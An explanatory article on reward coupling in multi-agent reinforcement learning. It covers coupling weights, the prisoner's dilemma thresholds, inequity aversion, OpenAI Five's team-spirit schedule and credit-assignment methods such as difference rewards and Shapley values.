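# Reward coupling between reinforcement-learning agents: set by hand or emergent

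## What reward coupling is

Reward coupling means that one agent's learning signal or incentives depend on another agent's rewards or behaviour. The idea belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Suppose two warehouse robots each earn a point for every parcel they deliver, so neither gains from the other's deliveries. If the designer instead rewards both robots for the total number of parcels delivered, each also gains when the other makes a delivery. A human designer usually decides how strong the coupling is, but researchers have also tried leaving that decision to an automatic search or to the agents.

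### Several learners in one environment

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards counting for less.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the Markov game, the standard extension of the single-agent setting to several agents. All agents act in the same state. Each chooses an action, and the joint action (the list of everyone's choices) determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own reward, which may depend on the other agents' actions as well as its own.

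The simplest way to learn in such a game is as an independent learner, which maximises its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Standard single-agent methods assume that the environment's behaviour is fixed, but here it changes as the other agents learn.

Many of the relevant methods use a policy gradient, which makes each action the agent took more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. To reduce noise, most versions replace the return with the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the average from that state. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) estimates the advantage by sampling several attempts at the same task, subtracting the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This avoids training a second network to predict the average. For example, four attempts with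 rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces GRPO to DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for training language-model agents.

The "group" in GRPO is a set of attempts, not a team of agents. The formula turns rewards into advantages, but someone still has to decide which agents' rewards to use.

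### Environment, training reward and behaviour

One agent can affect another's learning through the environment, through the training reward or through behaviour.

The environment can couple agents' rewards, as it does in the Coin Game. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used this small grid world as a test. A red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent earns one point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. If both agents take every coin they can reach, each scores zero on average. Neither agent's training reward includes the other's score, but each agent's score depends heavily on what the other does.

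Training the blue agent on the sum of the two scores changes its training reward but not the rules of the game. A red coin still earns it one point, but the red agent's loss of two now counts as its own, so the coin is worth −1 and the blue agent has a reason to leave it alone.

An agent's behaviour can have a similar effect to reward coupling without changing anyone's reward. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. A purely selfish co-player that meets it often enough does best to cooperate, because tit-for-tat answers a defection by defecting in the next round. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google that maximised only their own rewards but came to cooperate because each adapted to the other's play during a game. Opponent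 shaping, in which an agent learns to steer its co-player's learning, is another example.

The distinction between environment reward and training reward is partly a matter of labelling. In Wolfpack, a hunting game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two wolves chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward. That rule could be part of how hunting works, or a shared reward that a designer added. The usual convention is to take the rewards the environment gives each agent as given and to use "coupling weight" only for what is done to those rewards afterwards.

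### Coupling as a set of weights

Write $r_j$ for the reward that the environment pays agent $j$. The simplest coupling replaces agent $i$'s reward with a weighted sum:

$$r_i' = \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j$$

The coupling weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much of agent $j$'s reward goes into the reward agent $i$ trains on. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) writes these weights as a matrix that multiplies the vector of rewards. Each diagonal entry is the share of its own reward that an agent keeps, which the paper calls the agent's self-interest.

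Familiar set-ups are particular choices of weights. Independent learners have $w_{ii} = 1$ and every other weight at zero. A team reward sets all the weights to 1, so that every agent trains on the same total. Its well-known weakness is credit assignment, since one number for the whole team cannot show whose action earned it. With two agents, $w_{ii} = 1$ and a weight of −1 on the co-player give a zero-sum game: each trains on its lead over the other, and the two training rewards always cancel. (Some games, such as matching pennies, are zero-sum before anyone touches the weights.)

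Papers differ in whether they add another agent's reward or transfer it. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), agents sign a contract to exchange portions of their rewards. Each keeps a share $s$ and gives away the rest, so the total stays the same. When each of $n$ agents keeps $1/n$, the result is equivalent to a team reward. For two agents, training on $r_1 + w r_2$ gives the same preferences as keeping $s = 1/(1+w)$ of one's own reward and receiving $1-s$ of the other's, because the two expressions differ only by the positive factor $1+w$. A weight of 1 therefore corresponds to keeping half. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a different per-agent parameter, which balances private payoff against shared team payoff. These are mostly differences of notation, but the same value, such as 0.5, can mean different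 things in different papers.

A fixed weighted sum also cannot express a rule such as "reward the co-player only when it cleans the river", because that rule depends on the co-player's actions rather than its score. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, use an incentive function that can express such rules. It takes one agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and returns a reward for each of those other agents.

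### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest game in which coupling matters has two agents and two actions. Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with agent 1's reward first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

This is a social dilemma because each agent gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

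Independent learners find that equilibrium quickly, and the algebra shows why. Let agent 1 cooperate with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$. Agent 1's expected reward is

$$V_1 = -2 - p + 2q$$

Agent 1 loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 when agent 2 cooperates. But agent 1 controls only $p$, so it holds $q$ fixed when it computes its gradient. The term for agent 2's cooperation drops out, leaving a gradient of −1 regardless of what agent 2 does. The same is true for agent 2. Yang and colleagues derive the exact updates, and without incentives each step lowers the probability of cooperation by a constant amount. The agents end up with −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated.

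Changing the weights changes the gradient. Under a team reward, both agents train on $V_1 + V_2 = -4 + p + q$, and the gradient on $p$ becomes +1, so cooperation grows. Under zero-sum weights, agent 1 trains on $V_1 - V_2 = 3q - 3p$, and the gradient is −3, a stronger push towards defection than self-interest alone. The gradient changes sign at a weight between 0 and 1 on the other agent's reward. This weight is easy to calculate for this game but much harder for larger ones.

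Repeating the game ought to help, since tit-for-tat against itself is an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated version and earns −1 a round. Independent learners mostly miss it. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a memory of the previous round, so that five probabilities described its entire policy (one for the opening move and one for each possible last outcome). Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 a round. Weis and colleagues gave their agents a recurrent network that could draw on the full history of a 100-round game, and agents that trained only against each other still collapsed into mutual defection. (Their payoffs are the ones above plus 2 in every cell, which changes no incentive.)

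By default, two selfish learners that have only each other to learn from collapse into defection. Weis and colleagues found that the same kind of learner reached cooperation when half of each agent's training games were against randomly drawn fixed strategies.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Real cooperation is rarely a single action. Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas to better capture situations where an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. They take a Markov game, choose one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, and play them against each other to fill in a payoff table like the one above. If the table meets the conditions for a social dilemma, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

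In the test game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each and can fire a beam. An agent that takes two hits leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, independent learners fired often where apples were scarce and much less where they grew back fast.

Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, but when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. They argue that extra capacity helps agents learn the harder skill, which is hitting a moving rival (defection) in Gathering and hunting as a pair (cooperation) in Wolfpack.

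Coupling can make cooperation the higher-reward policy without making it any easier for agents to find. Someone who chooses the weights from the payoff table alone will miss this difference.

### Who sets the coupling

Reward coupling schemes range from hand-built to emergent. A scheme can be placed in this range by who decides the coupling's form (which rewards or actions enter, and through what formula), its strength, and its timing (when in training it applies and when it changes). The designer, an outer loop or the agents may decide each of these. An outer loop is a slower search or learning process that adjusts the rewards while the agents train on them.

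A fixed team reward is at the hand-built end of the range, because the designer decides everything about it before training starts. Most current schemes for teams of language models are also at this end. *Avalon-M1* (2026), for example, trains every agent on one collective advantage, and it reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty to the team's reward. Agents trained this way can develop any division of labour, but they cannot change the reward.

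Outer loops leave less of the coupling to be set by hand. An evolutionary search, for instance, can keep the reward terms under which agents did well. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) propose having a language model write the reward function from a plain description and revise it based on the agents' behavior. They argue that weights tuned by hand to balance individual and collective interests often fail once the mix of agents changes. That is plausible, but their replacement is still a proposal. The strongest results they cite come from single-agent robotics, and they list the multi-agent experiments that would test the idea as future work.

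In practice, "emergent" reward coupling means that the designer sets the conditions and leaves the coupling to form or fail. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, each agent learns its own incentive function alongside its policy, and so decides whom to pay, for what and how much. The designers still built the payment channel, capped each payment (at 3 in the prisoner's dilemma) and gave recipients no way to refuse. The agents of Weis and colleagues have no payment channel, and their coupling is about as emergent as any in the literature. But the designers chose to spend half the training games on random strategies, and without that choice the cooperation disappeared.

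All of this assumes a designer with authority over every agent, and often there isn't one. Foerster and colleagues mention self-driving cars, and cars from rival manufacturers will share roads but be trained separately. Yang and colleagues decide against a global reward partly because it scales badly to large populations and partly because self-interested parties may not adopt it. An owner also cannot add a rival's reward to its own agent's training without observing that reward, and Du and colleagues note that agents' reward functions may be confidential.

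Even if the rewards are visible, each owner controls only its own agent's weights. If the owner of agent 1 adopts the team reward and the owner of agent 2 does not, agent 1 learns to cooperate and agent 2 learns to defect, so the first owner gets −3 a round and the second gets 0. If both adopt it, they get −1 each, and if neither does, they get −2 each. The choice of weights therefore has the same payoffs as the game it was meant to fix. A binding contract to exchange rewards would solve this, provided that someone can enforce it. Without one, any coupling has to come from transfers of reward that benefit the agent making them, or from how the agents treat each other during play.

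## Adding other agents' rewards with fixed weights

A designer who controls every agent can sidestep that bargaining and write the other agents' rewards straight into each agent's own. With two agents, the simplest scheme trains each one on a weighted average:

$$r_i' = (1-w)\, r_i + w\, r_j$$

Setting $w = 0$ gives independent learners, and $w = 1/2$ is equivalent to a team reward. The designer picks $w$ before training and keeps it fixed.

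### The weight that secures cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, agent 1 now trains on these rewards:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | $-1$ | $-3 + 3w$ |
| **Agent 1 defects** | $-3w$ | $-2$ |

Cooperating gives a higher reward than defecting when $-1 > -3w$ against a cooperator, and when $-3 + 3w > -2$ against a defector. Both conditions reduce to $w > 1/3$. The gradient on agent 1's probability of cooperating is $3w - 1$, which is positive under the same condition. So at $w = 0.4$, two learners that previously ended up in mutual defection move steadily towards cooperation.

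If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 0 to 1 and the rest of the game stays the same, defecting against a cooperator yields $1 - 4w$ and cooperating against a defector yields $-3 + 4w$. Cooperation is then the better reply to a defector when $w$ exceeds 1/4, but to a cooperator only when $w$ exceeds 1/2. At $w = 0.4$, an agent facing a cooperator defects, because defecting yields −0.6 and cooperating yields −1. An agent facing a defector cooperates, getting −1.4 instead of −2. In the stable outcome, one agent defects and the other cooperates, and the cooperator's own reward is −3 a round.

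This is a borderline case, because a lone defection now gives a team total of −2, the same as mutual cooperation. Even a full team reward cannot distinguish the two outcomes. But $w = 0.4$ fails at a much smaller payoff for the lone defector. If that payoff is $T$, cooperation is the better reply to a cooperator only when $w$ is above $(1+T)/(3+T)$. At $T = 0.5$ that threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. A weight tuned to one game may therefore fail in another, even when the two differ by only half a point in one payoff.

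The weight each agent needs in order to cooperate also depends on the units of the rewards. If agent 2's rewards in the original game are multiplied by three, agent 1 cooperates at any weight above 1/7, because agent 2's gains now count for more in its average. Agent 2 needs a weight above 3/5. A team reward would train agent 2 to defect, because its cooperation costs it three points and brings agent 1 only two. Multiplying both agents' rewards by three would not change when either agent cooperates.

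### Almost aligned agents

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a game in which agents with nearly the same goals can do very badly without any reward coupling. The game is a good test of whether a small weight is enough for such agents.

Two agents each supply one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service's quality $q$ is the lower of the two choices. Humanity, which is not a player, cares only about $q$. Each agent earns $q$, plus a bonus of 4 if its part is the worse one or 2 if the parts are equal.

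If both choose 7, each earns 9. An agent that drops to 6 lowers the quality by one but gains two in bonus, so it earns 10. The other agent's best reply to 6 is 5, which earns it 9, whereas matching would earn 8. Undercutting pays in the same way at every level above 0. At 0, neither agent can go lower, and an agent that raises its quality alone loses its bonus and gains nothing. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose 0, which earns each of them 2. Yet the agents' rewards are never more than 4 apart, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more quality levels can bring the alignment arbitrarily close to perfect. They expect ordinary learners, including gradient ascent and Q-learning, to end up at 0.

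With a fixed weight $w$, agents that both choose quality $k$ each train on a reward of $k + 2$, whatever the value of $w$. Undercutting by one level gives $k - 1 + 4(1-w)$, which is less than $k + 2$ once $w$ exceeds 1/4. The best outcome is then stable, but so is every other matched pair, including the one at 0. Neither agent can raise the lower quality by itself, so learners that have already reached 0 have no incentive to move back up.

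The threshold also depends on the size of the steps in which quality can change, which has little to do with how aligned the agents are. If the steps have size $\delta$, undercutting stops benefiting an agent at $w = 1/2 - \delta/4$. With steps of 0.1, the weight has to exceed 0.475, which is almost a full team reward. The threshold depends on the bonus relative to the smallest possible sacrifice in quality, and the overall stakes don't affect it.

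### How little sharing is enough

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), whose matrix of reward transfers the previous section introduced, generalize the threshold by finding the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. With two agents, this share is $1 - w$ at the threshold, so it is 2/3 in the original prisoner's dilemma above. It is 3/4 in their version of the game because a cooperator gives its partner three points for each point it gives up, rather than two.

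They require cooperation to be the best choice whatever the others do, because if it were best only against other cooperators, a second, worse equilibrium could survive, as it does in the quality game. In a game where each act of cooperation raises the total reward, an equal split among all $n$ agents always meets this requirement because it amounts to a team reward, so the level lies between $1/n$ and 1.

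More agents usually means more sharing. Suppose that cooperating costs an agent $d$ and creates a benefit $c$, spread evenly over the $n - 1$ others. By defecting, the agent keeps a share $s$ of the $d$ it saves. By cooperating, it gets back only its small cut of what the others gain, $(1-s)c/(n-1)$. Setting the two equal gives

$$s^* = \frac{c}{c + d(n-1)}$$

With $c = 2$ and $d = 1$, as in the table above, an agent can keep at most about 67 per cent of its reward in a pair, 50 per cent in a group of three, about 18 per cent in a group of ten, and about 2 per cent in a group of a hundred.

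That result depends on who affects whom. In a ring where each agent's cooperation benefits a single neighbour, the formula stays the same if all agents must share equally with everyone, and most of what they give goes to agents whose behaviour makes no difference to them. If transfers can be aimed, each agent gives only to the neighbour that helps it and keeps $c/(c+d)$ of its own reward, or 2/3, however large the ring. Willis and colleagues also try a ring in which everyone affects everyone but the effect halves with each step of distance. Giving to the two nearest agents is again enough, and the share each agent keeps levels off at $c/(c+4d)$ as the ring grows, which is 1/3 with these payoffs.

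Aimed transfers do not always improve on equal sharing. In a game called Tycoon, one agent deals with all the others, who deal only with it. The tycoon has to transfer reward to every one of them, so the share kept falls with group size just as fast as under equal sharing. But in a three-agent game with no pattern to its payoffs, aimed transfers raise the share kept from 0.364 to 0.487.

For games like that last one, Willis and colleagues compute the weights with a linear program, which maximises the smallest share that any agent keeps, subject to linear constraints. Each agent's outgoing shares must sum to one, and defecting must give an agent no more reward than cooperating, whatever the others choose. With $n$ agents, the second condition requires $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ constraints. On a laptop, the program took 0.02 seconds for eight agents and 86 seconds for seventeen, roughly tripling with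 each agent added. Listing the payoffs of a thirty-agent game would take about 30 billion numbers.

When players' rewards are asymmetric, the measure still finds weights that secure cooperation, but it doesn't determine how to divide the rewards fairly, and faster computers would not solve this. Willis and colleagues triple one player's rewards, much as in the example with units above. Each player can then keep half of its own reward, but the higher-reward player needs to give its partner only 1/18 of its reward to secure cooperation. It cannot keep the remaining 8/18, because it would again have an incentive to defect. If that surplus goes to the partner, both end up with equal rewards, which may be unfair to the higher-reward player because it brought in three quarters of the total.

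Equal weights also cannot assign different roles to identical agents. In another three-player game, total reward is highest when exactly two agents cooperate and one defects. With equal weights, the right level of sharing makes all three versions of this outcome stable but does not determine which agent defects. A matrix of unequal weights can do so if someone chooses the defector in advance, and each agent then keeps as little as 3/11 of its reward.

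### Thresholds in games that agents must learn

All of this assumes a payoff table. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* measures the same threshold in grid worlds, where nobody can write one down. The method deliberately starts with selfish agents, trains them until their policies settle, then lowers the share of reward they keep in stages of 18 million environment steps. The estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total found. If even agents with entrenched selfish policies switch to cooperating at that share, cooperation is probably the only outcome training can settle on.

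In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some remain nearby. The group collected an average of 295 apples an episode when the agents kept 0.33 of their reward and 540 when they kept 0.29, so the threshold lies between those values. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.29. One agent there cleaned the river and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of the others' harvest.

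A full team reward for seven agents corresponds to each keeping 1/7, or about 0.14, of its own reward, so these agents could keep around twice that. Keeping the larger share also seems to work better. In fresh runs without the gradual schedule, agents at the measured threshold earned higher totals in both games than agents on a full team reward. According to the paper, this may be because the larger personal stake makes credit assignment easier and leaves fewer lazy agents. With five random seeds per setting, the ranking is only suggestive, but it agrees with other work on team rewards.

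The thresholds also depend on the agents' starting policies. Agents that had first learned the game alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the measured threshold, though they learned more slowly.

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, although it looked like one to its designers. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, and green ones reward every agent. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones does better in the long run even if it counts only its own reward. Ordinary learners missed this because the extra reward arrives so late, and they discovered it only when training added players one at a time. They failed to cooperate because they hadn't learned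 what was in their own interest, and no coupling weight fixes that.

### Rewarding equality as well as totals

A weighted average takes no notice of how unequal the rewards are. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics that does:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\, 0)$$

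The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for being behind, a crude model of envy, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for being ahead, a crude model of guilt. Although $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed, the effective weight on another agent's reward is negative while that agent is ahead and positive while it is behind.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector is three points ahead, so its training reward is $-3\beta$. When $\beta > 1/3$, an agent whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating than by defecting. But a lone cooperator gets $-3 - 3\alpha$, which is worse than the $-2$ of mutual defection at every setting. Mutual defection therefore stays stable, and the envy weight $\alpha$ increases an agent's loss from being the only one to cooperate.

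Envy becomes useful when agents can punish. In both games that Hughes and colleagues used, five agents collect apples and can fine each other. A fine subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that imposes it and 50 from its target's. Because rewards arrive at different times, each agent compares running totals that give older rewards less weight. The strongest results came at $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. This $\beta$ is far below the 1/3 of the one-shot game, presumably in part because the penalty applies at every step while the gap between totals lasts.

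In Cleanup, the original version of the river game above, guilt helped but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two did most of the cleaning, and the group's return rose well above that of selfish learners. Cleaning is the quickest way to reduce the guilt penalty, since it grows apples for everyone else. In Harvest, the original version of the commons game, envy worked much better than guilt. A single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined whoever picked too many. Delaying the penalties removed the benefit in both games, so much of their benefit came from making a distant loss immediate.

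Both approaches had drawbacks. The envious agents preserved the apples but lost a large part of the group's reward to fines. Guilt wasted no reward, but it worked only if most of the group felt it, since guilty agents are easy to exploit. A designer also has to know which kind of game the agents are in before choosing between the two.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a conference manuscript that went online only in July 2026, fold altruism and fairness into one expression. For two agents with positive returns it is

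$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own return, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. At $\rho = 1$, the formula is the plain weighted average. With the settings used for Cleanup, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, and ten apples to divide, an even split is worth 5 to the agent, keeping all ten is worth about 0.02, and the other agent taking all ten is worth about 1.7. Under a plain average with the same $\alpha$, giving all ten away would be worth the most to the agent. The formula uses whole future returns, so an agent can accept a gap now if it expects the gap to close later.

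They tested two agents in a hard version of Cleanup where the cleaning tool fails half the time. With their reward, both agents cleaned in nine of ten trials, whereas with a team reward, one agent cleaned and the other took the apples in all ten. Collective reward per step was 0.31 with their reward, 0.18 with the team reward, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 with selfish learners. In Harvest, their reward also scored highest, at 0.72 against 0.58 for the team reward, but that comparison used only one random seed.

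The team reward led to a lower team total, even though it rewards that total, because the agents trained on it had settled into a division of labour that was stable but not the best available. A preference for equality pushed them out of it. Training on a different reward can therefore improve an objective more than training on the objective itself. But this evidence comes from two agents, and inequity aversion was designed for groups of five with an established practice of fining. Wei and colleagues also searched for $\alpha$ and $\rho$ separately in each game, and chose a $\rho$ of 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. They suggest finding these values automatically as the natural next step.

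### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

The best-known fixed formula belongs to OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Dota 2 sets two teams of five heroes against each other. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each hero an individual reward for events such as deaths and resources collected, and mixed it with the team's average reward $\bar r$:

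$$r_i' = (1-\tau)\, r_i + \tau\, \bar r$$

They called $\tau$ "team spirit". Because the average includes a hero's own reward, $\tau = 0.3$ gives that reward a weight of 0.76 and each teammate's a weight of 0.06. At $\tau = 0.8$ the weights are 0.36 and 0.16, and at $\tau = 1$ every hero's reward on the team has a weight of 0.2. The coupling between teams was negative because the reward function also subtracted the opposing team's rewards.

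The team wins or loses together, so full sharing was the obvious target. OpenAI started with a low $\tau$ because sharing increases the variance of the policy gradient. When a hero trains on the team average, its reward also depends on the other four heroes' luck and mistakes. Early on, when the heroes still had to learn to fight and collect gold, a mostly individual reward gave them a clearer signal. Once they had those skills, a higher $\tau$ made it worthwhile to sacrifice one hero's gains for the team.

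Over the ten months of the original run, team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0. OpenAI then trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on a cleaner schedule. Rerun's team spirit began to rise from 0.3 on day 13 and reached 0.8 within a day or two. OpenAI planned to raise it to 1.0, but Rerun matched the original agent's skill before that happened.

This is still hand-built coupling, since people chose both the values and the dates. Some teams of language-model agents now train with auxiliary rewards that fade on a similar schedule. In the original run, the engineers adjusted settings when progress stalled. Berner and colleagues don't claim that the settings were optimal, and they changed the learning rate, the planning horizon and the amount of exploration in the same run. The win over the champions shows that a team trained on a hand-set schedule can reach the top of a very hard game,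 but it is much less clear how much team spirit contributed.

### When one number is enough

One advantage of fixed weights is that anyone can read, log and reset them. Willis and colleagues point out that agents commit to their shares once, before play, whereas payments for particular actions would require setting a payment for every joint action in every state. The designer also rarely has to find the exact threshold, because in a true social dilemma every level of sharing between the threshold and an equal split makes cooperation the best choice. A designer in doubt can set a higher level within that range.

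That last argument is the strongest, but it holds better in theory than in training. Oversharing does no harm in a payoff table. In Commons Harvest and Clean Up it appears to reduce performance somewhat, and in Externality Mushrooms, where there was no dilemma, sharing did slight harm. The argument also depends on the agents' rewards being in comparable units. In the example where agent 2's rewards were three times too large, even an equal split was too little sharing, and sharing more would have meant giving agent 2 a larger weight on its partner's reward than on its own.

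A fixed weight is hard to improve on for one well-understood game with a stable set of agents, as in OpenAI Five. It works poorly when the rewards drift during training, when agents join or leave, or when the same agents have to handle many games. Each of those changes moves the threshold, but the weight stays the same until somebody notices and recalculates it. Agents that learn how much reward to give each other can at least adjust those amounts to the scale of the rewards.

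## Dividing credit for a shared reward

A full team reward avoids most of the difficulty of choosing weights, but it still requires credit assignment, which gets harder as the team grows.

### A small effect in a large total

Suppose 100 warehouse robots each deliver a parcel in half of all rounds, at random, and every robot's reward is the team's total. One robot compares two routes, one that always ends in a delivery and one that never does. The better route raises the total by 1, but the other 99 robots' combined deliveries have a standard deviation of about 5 per round. The robot therefore needs roughly 200 trials of each route before the difference is twice its standard error. In a team of ten, it would need about 18. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of teammates, even though the better route always adds the same amount to the total.

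In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer distinguish two properties of an agent's reward. A reward is "factored" if the whole system benefits whenever the agent raises its own reward. It is "learnable" to the extent that it depends on the agent's own move and not on the moves of others. A team reward is factored by definition, but in a large team it is barely learnable. A robot's own delivery count is highly learnable, but in a social dilemma it isn't factored. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, it is generally impossible for every agent's reward to be both factored and perfectly learnable. The practical aim is to keep rewards factored and make them as learnable as possible.

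### Lazy agents and spurious rewards

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018) described two problems besides slow learning. At DeepMind, they trained pairs of agents in small mazes where each agent saw only a few squares around it.

When a single central learner controlled both agents, it often settled on a policy in which one agent did everything and the other, the lazy agent, did nothing. This happens when one agent learns something useful first. The second agent's early attempts then get in the way and lower the team reward, so training discourages it from trying.

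A team reward gives agents no incentive to free-ride unless effort is penalized, although people often describe lazy agents as free riders. An agent that stops contributing usefully lowers its own reward by the full amount the team loses. The lazy agent in these mazes would have earned more by helping, but it never got past the stage at which its attempts to help did harm.

When agents learn separately but share a team reward, each can receive spurious rewards that its own actions did not earn. If one agent reaches the goal while its partner spins in a corner out of sight, both get the reward, and training makes spinning more likely. Sunehag and colleagues cite Claus and Boutilier's earlier finding that independent learners cannot tell a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment. Such learners failed even in a game with two agents, three actions each and no changing state.

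The proposed remedy leaves the team reward alone and splits up the prediction of it. Each agent $i$ has a network that estimates a value $\tilde Q_i$ from its own observations $h^i$ and action $a^i$, and training fits the sum of these estimates to the team's return:

$$Q(h, a) \approx \sum_i \tilde Q_i(h^i, a^i)$$

After training, each agent picks its own highest-value action. This also maximises the sum of the agents' values, so no central controller is needed. Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven two-player tasks, and the designs that decomposed value into this sum clearly outperformed both independent learners and ordinary central control.

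The weakness of adding the agents' separate values is that the sum cannot represent an action that is good only when the partner takes it too. Suppose two agents earn the team 1 point by going to a place together, and lose it 1 point if only one goes. If each currently goes 10 per cent of the time, going is worth −0.8 to the team on average and staying is worth −0.1. Agents that choose by their separate values will therefore both stay.

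### The difference reward

Write $G(z)$ for the team's score when the agents make the joint move $z$, and $G(z_{-i})$ for the score the team would have had without agent $i$. The difference reward is

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Now let agent $i$ switch from action $a$ to action $b$ while the others keep their actions. The second term does not involve agent $i$'s action, so it cancels:

$$D_i(b) - D_i(a) = G(b, z_{-i}) - G(a, z_{-i})$$

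The team gains the same amount as the agent does when the agent switches. This holds for any subtracted term that agent $i$ cannot influence, and *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the general result that every reward of this form is factored.

The subtraction also removes most of the noise. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains that subtracting leaves the reward's response to the agent's own move unchanged while greatly reducing its response to other agents' moves. In the warehouse, the robot's difference reward is exactly 1 on the good route and 0 on the bad one, so one trial of each is enough to tell which is better.

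Wolpert and Tumer call a slightly more general version the wonderful life utility. It replaces the agent's action with a fixed default, which can be removing the agent. The related aristocrat utility subtracts the team's average score over the actions the agent might have taken. It is usually easier to learn from, but it requires computing that average.

The guarantee covers one agent changing at a time. If two agents stand on the same target and a second target is empty, each would gain 1 by moving there alone, but if both move at once, the team still covers only one target.

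Difference rewards also require knowing what $G$ would have been without each agent. A designer with a simulator or a formula for $G$ can compute this with one extra evaluation per agent, but nobody can rerun a day in a real warehouse with one robot removed.

### Separate, shared and joint targets

Suppose $G$ is the number of targets a team covers. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, is another way to divide this score among the agents. Each agent's share is the average amount it adds to $G$ when it joins, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled.

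| Situation | Team score | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents on separate targets, a third idle | 2 | 1 each, idle agent 0 | 1 each, idle agent 0 |
| Two agents on the same target | 1 | 0 each | 1/2 each |
| One agent at a target that needs two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two agents at a target that needs two | 1 | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Under a team reward, the idle agent in the first row would receive 2, the same as the agents that covered the targets.

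In the second row, the target stays covered if either agent leaves, so difference rewards give both agents 0 although the team has scored a point. The Shapley value looks fairer because it gives each agent 0.5. An agent adds 1 in the half of the possible orders where it arrives first, and nothing in the half where it arrives second. Unlike difference rewards, Shapley values always add up to the team's score.

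But the fairer division can give the wrong incentive. Suppose a second, empty target is worth 0.4. If one of the two agents moves there, the team's score rises from 1 to 1.4. An agent trained on its Shapley value would stay, because its half of the first target is worth 0.5, while one trained on its difference reward would move, because staying earns it nothing.

Shapley values also take more computation than difference rewards. An exact calculation for ten agents requires scoring 1,024 possible subteams, whereas the ten difference rewards require only 11 scores, one for the full team and one for each team with a single agent missing.

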